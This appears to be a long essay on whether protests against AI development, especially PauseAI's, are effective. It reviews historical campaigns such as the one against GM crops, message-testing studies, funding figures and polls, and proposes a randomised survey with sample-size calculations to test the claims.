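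Harrison also chose technologies that somebody had restrained and that protest might have affected. A list of successes can refute the claim that protest never works against powerful industries, but it can't show how often protest works, because it leaves out the failures. One commenter argued that there is also a bias in the other direction, because when protesters stop a technology early, people later assume it was doomed anyway and forget the protest.

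Even the successes differ from AI in important ways. SCoPEx was stopped before it released anything, and people who fear superintelligence want the same for AI. But SCoPEx was a university project, and Harrison suspected that universities give in to public pressure more easily than companies with billions invested. By that reasoning, the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did more of the research. AI labs also have no obvious substitute for frontier models, whereas CFC makers could switch to profitable alternatives. Several of the successes also followed disasters or discoveries: Hiroshima, Fukushima and the hole in the ozone layer.

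Genetically modified crops are the exception, since nothing had gone visibly wrong with them. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on a separate study of the campaign against them and surveyed six expert historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The mad cow disease outbreak, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the arrival of the first modified crops in Europe helped set off the change, though these events had little to do with the crops' safety. Campaigners had been organising since the 1980s and were ready to use them.

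Small stunts drew a lot of coverage. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. Harrison found no anti-GM demonstration of tens of thousands of people in those years. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products in 1998 and 1999, several governments imposed national bans, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from 1999 to 2002. By 2018 Europe grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

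Harrison didn't conclude that protesters could soon win a pause on AI. The campaigners of the 1990s had Green parties in several governments, and each country could act alone, but AI protesters in 2023 had no governing party on their side. Consumer boycotts also looked less promising because the labs weren't building models for short-term profit and gave many of them away.

One of the study's reasons for optimism has since weakened. Harrison thought AI companies were probably spending less on AI lobbying than biotechnology companies had spent on theirs, which came to more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. By 2026, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a single political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million. Mikhail Samin had warned of this in the comments on Harrison's article, saying that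 politicians saw AI as more like the railways than like CFCs, and that only a clear scientific consensus on the danger would change that.

Many effective altruists also think the campaign against genetically modified crops was wrong about the science. One commenter advised them to separate a movement's goals from its methods and learn from the methods. That is reasonable, but the best-studied success in this literature is still a case where, in their view, protest helped the wrong side win.

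### Which harms move people to act

Elmore and Miller relied on polls about what people believe, but until recently there was almost no research on what would lead people to act on those beliefs. Social Change Lab, the British group that studied Just Stop Oil, proposed a six-month, $52,750 project to study this question. An article from the group in Waging Nonviolence (2025) described resistance to AI as scattered and local, with sparks that had "yet to connect and take flame".

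In March 2026 the Lab reported a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental damage scored highest on the Lab's index, at 100, followed by job losses at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and, last, human extinction at 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

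The index appears to score each harm relative to the most mobilising one, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act to prevent it. The petition figure covers all participants and doesn't show which harm persuaded them to sign. The news may also have affected the answers. Anger about child safety surged in the week when the scandal over fake nude images made by Grok, xAI's chatbot, peaked.

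An earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025), tested different messages on 1,063 people and had a similar result on extinction, with existential risk mobilising them least. Jobs and children mobilised them most, so the two studies' results differ on jobs. A King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people found that seven in ten feared the economic effects of AI-driven job losses, according to *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026). People can evidently worry about something without being willing to act on it, as the experiment with political statements about AI also found.

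This is awkward for PauseAI, because its main reason for a pause is the one least likely to make people turn out. The forum post cites real behaviour that fits the same pattern. About 300 people came to the London march in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, and people who live beside a building site have an unusually direct interest in it. About 1,000 people also joined a march explicitly "against AI extinction" that November, so the subject can draw a crowd, though another might have drawn a larger one.

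Elmore argued in 2023 that a pause would prevent or limit every kind of harm from AI, not only extinction. Miller thought a movement that admitted only well-informed people worried about extinction would be ten times harder to build. He leaned towards a broad coalition, but said he was quite uncertain and asked his critics for their views.

### Whether the method is still neglected

In October 2023, Elmore said that the only money she knew of from EA or related sources that had gone to public advocacy on AI safety was a grant from Lightspeed Grants and gifts from smaller donors. Harrison knew of no full-time organiser in Britain. A commenter found it strange that EA organisations would spend tens of millions of dollars on technical research, which might never work, but not even tens of thousands on protests.

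The sums have grown but are still small. PauseAI US, the best-known American protest group, has three staff and projected a budget of $440,000 for 2026, in line with the previous year. It hoped to raise $1 million. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. The industry-aligned political fund has more than 280 times PauseAI US's budget. Anthropic gave $20 million, about 45 times that budget, to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation and opposes the fund.

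The claim that nobody is applying public pressure no longer holds for the AI industry as a whole. By the spring of 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, over twice as many as three months earlier. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. These campaigners mostly care about water, noise and electricity bills, but they may already have slowed the building of AI infrastructure more than any picket at a lab.

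Protest about extinction therefore remains neglected by the standards of political spending, though less so than in 2023. The change is larger for an individual deciding whether to attend. One more person added about 3% to the crowd in San Francisco in October 2023, but about 0.1% in London in November 2026.

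## Which claims could be tested, and how

A protest's effects are much harder to measure than its size, and few people in this debate said what result would change their minds. People can make their claims about these effects testable by naming an outcome, predicting whether protest will raise or lower it, setting a time limit, and choosing a comparison.

A complaint in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* was that PauseAI was acting too early, in ways that "risk being massively net negative". This warns of harm but doesn't specify an outcome, date or comparison, so no result could count against it. A testable version might be that people who read about a protest at an AI lab will be less likely to want stricter AI laws a month later than similar people who read about the same danger with no mention of the protest.

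A simple forecast can be checked without a comparison group. For example, Manifold, a website where people bet play money on predictions, had a market on whether an anti-AI protest in a Western country would draw 10,000 people by the end of 2025. The answer was no. The question was well specified, but it covered only the size of protests. To learn whether protests of that size do any good, researchers would have to know what would have happened without them, which they usually estimate from a similar group of people who didn't see a protest.

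Critics' own choices can also spoil a test. If they stayed away from protests and then cited the small crowds, as Elmore complained in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, turnout in those years partly reflected their own decision not to attend.

### The six considerations of October 2023

Some people did try to pin the questions down early on. *The International PauseAI Protest* listed six open considerations about protesting for a pause:

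- whether it would polarise opinion on AI safety
- whether an activist movement could keep high standards of reasoning, and how much damage it would do without them
- whether it would harm other work on AI safety
- how effective advocacy is in general
- whether calls for a pause are harder than other demands to satisfy with empty gestures, or "safety-washing"
- whether it is worth the AI safety community's time

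The last four are too broad to test as they stand. "Advocacy", for example, covers everything from a letter to a general strike. But the post broke most of the four into narrower questions, several of which were already empirical, such as whether protests would turn AI into a partisan issue, whether polarisation stalls policy, and whether employers would discriminate against protesters.

Economists commonly study discrimination in hiring by sending employers matched applications that differ in one detail. Here, half of the applications would mention volunteering for PauseAI and half would mention volunteering for something uncontroversial. If 20% of ordinary applicants get an interview, researchers would need about 950 applications of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 15% among those who mention PauseAI. The few leading labs would probably notice 1,900 fictitious applicants,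 so the test is more practical for technology companies in general, though they may react quite differently from the labs.

The post also asked how valuable it would be to found an AI protest movement if one was going to arise anyway. The answer depends on what a movement that never existed would have done. Another question was whether people should weigh the consequences of public advocacy at all or simply say what they believe, which no survey can answer.

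Few people followed up the empirical questions. *Go Mobilize*, the 2023 study of protests against genetically modified crops, noted that there was no significant research on whether AI protests work. Two years later, a donor to PauseAI wrote in *Where I am donating in 2025* that the evidence on protest had turned out better than expected. But the good studies covered nationwide protests, and the donor found none on small ones. The donor suspected, with less confidence, that small protests help too.

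### What would count against each claim

Opponents of protest made the first nine claims in this table, and supporters made the other seven.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early protests make people less open to later arguments | Empirical | A later talk persuades people who saw a protest as well as it persuades others | No |
| Protesters look like cranks | Empirical | Most people who see an AI protest think the protesters are ordinary people | Not for AI protests |
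| Protests reduce trust in moderate AI safety groups | Empirical | Trust is just as high among people who saw a protest | Not for AI; moderates gained slightly in experiments on other causes |
| Protests make AI a partisan issue | Empirical | The gap between parties grows no faster among people who see protests | Only polls without a comparison group |
| Protests make labs less cooperative | Empirical | Labs give outsiders as much access after a protest as before | Single cases; no visible loss at Google DeepMind |
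| Employers reject protesters | Empirical | Matched applicants get equally many interviews | No |
| Protesters overrate their own tactics | Empirical | Their forecasts are as accurate as their critics' | Partly; activists for other causes were too hopeful about extreme tactics |
| It is wrong to change minds with slogans | Value judgement | Nothing | Not applicable |
| PauseAI may be "massively net negative" | Too vague | Nothing, until someone names an outcome and a date | No |
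| Protests raise public demand for AI regulation | Empirical | Demand is no higher after news of a protest than after news of the risk alone | No |
| Small AI protests get unusually heavy news coverage | Empirical | Equally small protests about other subjects get as many reports | No systematic count |
| Large protests need small ones first | Empirical | Large protests often start without them | Anecdotes on both sides |
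| Outside pressure strengthens worried lab staff | Empirical | Staff raise safety no more often after a protest | Mostly protesters' own reports |
| EA funders will go on neglecting mass movements | Empirical | They give such groups $10 million or more before 2030 | Not yet settled |
| Protests make a pause more respectable | Too vague | Nothing, until someone says who has to accept it and by when | No |
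| People who expect a catastrophe ought to say so publicly | Value judgement | Nothing | Not applicable |

The vague claims can be made testable. Pollsters could measure whether "juvenile stunts" make advocates of AI safety look less serious, as a critic complained in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*. In YouGov's *Protests* (2026), a spring survey of 1,140 American citizens, 56% thought that recent protesters, whatever their cause, were mostly ordinary people. Most respondents were judging protesters as outsiders, since only 23% had ever been to a protest. Pollsters could put the same question to people who had just watched a video of a picket at OpenAI.

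The forecast about funding comes from the Manifold market *Will mass-movement political activism for AI regulation (such as "PauseAI") get $10m+*, which stood at 71% in April 2025. The question counts groups that organise protests or letter-writing campaigns and excludes think tanks that mainly try to persuade officials. The market's creator promised to check grantmakers' published records in 2030. A yes would show that donors had changed their minds, but they could still be wrong about whether protest works.

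### A randomised survey

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI protests. The nearest studies are the message tests by Social Change Lab, described in *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In both, people read about harms from AI but not about protests. One fairly cheap survey could fill much of this gap.

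Researchers would recruit a large sample of adults and randomly divide them into three groups:

- The protest group reads or watches real news coverage of a protest at an AI lab.
- The risk group gets coverage of the same danger, of the same length and from the same outlet, with no protest in it.
- The control group gets a news item about something unrelated.

Everyone would then answer the same questions, mainly whether the government should regulate AI more strictly and whether they trust AI safety researchers. The researchers running the study should publish the questions and their planned analysis beforehand, so that nobody can pick the most convenient result later.

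The risk group matters most because it separates the effect of the warning from the effect of the protest. Suppose that 60% of the control group want stricter regulation, as do 66% of the risk group and 63% of the protest group. Without the risk group, the survey would show only that news of a protest raises support by three points, and PauseAI could call that a success. The risk group shows that the warning alone raised support by six points and that the protesters made it less persuasive. If support in the risk group were 60% instead, the three-point rise would be due to the protest itself.

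Someone who fears that protesters will discredit moderates should expect the protest group to trust researchers less than the risk group does, while someone who expects a positive radical flank effect should expect it to trust them more. If support for regulation rose while trust fell, both sides would be partly right.

**How many people it would take.** Suppose that 60% of the risk group want stricter regulation, and that news of a protest raises this to 63%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for the size of each group is

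n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.60 and 0.63, this is 7.84 × 0.4731 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,120. A common correction, which allows for the fact that people come in whole numbers, brings it to about 4,200. The requirement grows quickly as the effect gets smaller:

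| Rise in support to detect | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 65% | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 60% to 63% | 4,200 | 12,600 |
| 60% to 62% | 9,400 | 28,300 |
| 60% to 61% | 37,700 | 113,100 |

A sample of 12,600 is large but realistic, since Battiston and colleagues surveyed almost as many people for their experiment on political statements. Three points is also a sensible target, because their pessimistic statement raised support for government action by more than twice that, so an effect too small for this survey to detect would be modest by comparison. With 4,200 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about two points either way, so even a result near zero would rule out both a large backlash and a large benefit. To guard against a false positive on either of the two main questions, the researchers would need about 5,000 people per group.

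*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for message tests in the United States and Britain. That is about $8 per participant if 1,600 was the total, or $4 if it was the number in each country. At those prices, recruiting 12,600 people would cost between $52,000 and $104,000, not counting salaries, which is at most a quarter of PauseAI US's projected budget for 2026.

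A survey that showed people only one article about the protests would mostly measure the effect of that article. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported a demonstration at Downing Street under a headline about protesters taking scientists' warning to the government. It linked the protest to an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026), published four days later on a conservative American website, covered protests in San Francisco, at OpenAI's office in Bellevue and in Poland, and put the word "protests" in quotation marks. People who read only the first article would have a very different idea of who was protesting from people who read only the second.

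The researchers should therefore collect perhaps 20 reports of protests at labs, including hostile ones, and give each participant one at random. For the risk group, they could edit the protesters out of a report and leave the warning in. This would be easy with the article about Downing Street, where the warning came from a scientist, and much harder with Eastman's, which is mostly about the protesters. If half of the protest group saw friendly coverage and half saw hostile coverage, the survey could detect a difference of about four points between the halves.

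The survey described so far would measure only immediate reactions. To test whether protests make people less willing to listen later, the researchers would have to contact everyone again after a month or so, show them all the same short talk by an AI scientist, and see whether it persuades fewer people in the protest group than in the risk group. Some people would drop out. In the survey about Just Stop Oil's motorway protests, 81% of participants answered a second time. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with about 5,200 people per group to finish with 4,200.

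### What the survey would miss

Participants read what the researchers give them, but in ordinary life editors decide which protests people hear about and which pictures they see. Mills's report on the London march of 5 December 2026 began with the giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg leading the march. A quieter march might not have been reported. Researchers could give more weight to articles with more readers, but they would still have to estimate separately how many people a protest reaches.

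A survey of the public also can't show how ministers, journalists or the labs' managers react. There are too few of them for a large experiment, and they know a lot about AI already. A three-point change among voters could matter less than one well-placed official who dismisses the whole field after seeing a blockade, or who asks for a briefing after reading about a march.

A month is also too short to capture slow effects. Richard Ngo feared that early exaggerations would become a burden over five or ten years, and a small group may need years to train organisers who are ready when the public becomes alarmed. Researchers could survey the same people every year, but most of them would see other protests and a lot of other AI news in the meantime, which would obscure the difference between the groups.

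### Tests in the street and polls over time

Campaigners could run some experiments themselves. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes one that researchers ran with Extinction Rebellion UK, covering more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. For a week before a local event, each user saw one randomly chosen version of an advertisement. Some versions urged people to come and others politely invited them, and the pictures showed protests, climate damage such as flooding, or a diverse group of people. PauseAI could do the same with a picture of a picket and a picture of a scientist, and count the sign-ups from each. This would help it recruit, but it would not show how many people the picket put off, because they would just scroll past.

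Randomly choosing towns for protests would be a nearly impossible way to test the effect of small pickets. Suppose that 5% of a town's residents notice a picket and that it raises support for regulation among them by three points. Support in the whole town then rises by 0.15 points, and a survey would need more than 1.6 million people in each group to detect it. Polls taken before and after a march of 300 people would have the same problem, however carefully the pollsters timed them.

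Protests against data centres have been much larger and more widespread, and polls were taken both before and as they grew. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to a data centre in people's own area rose by 12 points to 61% between two surveys in 2026, while Americans' wider views of AI stayed about the same. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by three points to 80% among Democrats and by five to 58% among Republicans, but fell by 11 to 61% among independents. The gap between the two parties narrowed slightly, from 24 points to 22, during months of local protest.

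Opinion about data centres looks more partisan. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported a July 2026 poll in which 53% of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Opposition had also grown faster among Democrats. Protesters may have contributed, but so may electricity bills, the midterm campaign and the Trump administration's support for the industry. The polls can't separate these causes without a similar group that heard nothing about the protests. They also concern buildings near people's homes, so the results may have little bearing on a protest about extinction outside an office.

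### The 2025 forum poll and its prediction market

On 12 October 2025, in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK asked EA Forum readers what effect protests for a pause, stop or slowdown in AI development had had on the world. Readers could choose "net positive", "none / negligible" or "net negative" by marking their agreement with one of three comments, and the result would settle a prediction market. The comments had karma scores of 2, 1 and 1, which are separate from the agreement votes. Nobody replied to explain their choice.

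People who bet on this market were predicting how forum readers would vote. Suppose protests had reduced public support for regulation by two points, but 70% of voters thought they had helped. The market would have paid everyone who bet on "net positive", and a trader who knew the truth and bet on it would have lost. Manifold's *Is slowing down AGI good for AI safety?* has the same weakness, because a poll also settles it.

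The voters also had very little evidence. No experiment had measured the effects of AI protests, so they had to rely on arguments they had already heard on the forum. Each voter could decide which effects counted toward "net positive" and how to weigh a new volunteer against an annoyed researcher. The poll had no "don't know" option, though that might have been the most defensible answer.

Forum polls are usually small and self-selected. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, an EA Forum post from August 2025, drew 39 votes, and its author warned that the sample could be heavily biased. Even a random sample of 39 forum readers would have had a margin of error of about 16 points. One commenter also noted that the question was worded in terms of what was "OK", which made it about what is ethically permissible rather than what would be best. Two people who agreed completely about the effects of slowing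 AI could therefore have voted differently.

These polls are still a reasonable way for an organiser who worries about the unilateralist's curse to find out whether most informed peers expect a protest to do harm. Miller's question could serve that purpose if enough people answered it and they weren't mainly his supporters.

A prediction market could also cover the effects of protest if its creators tied it to the randomised survey. Before anyone collected the answers, traders would bet on whether trust in AI safety researchers would be higher or lower in the protest group than in the risk group, and by how many points. Critics who expect protests to discredit moderates would have to say how large a drop they expect, and PauseAI's supporters how large a rise.
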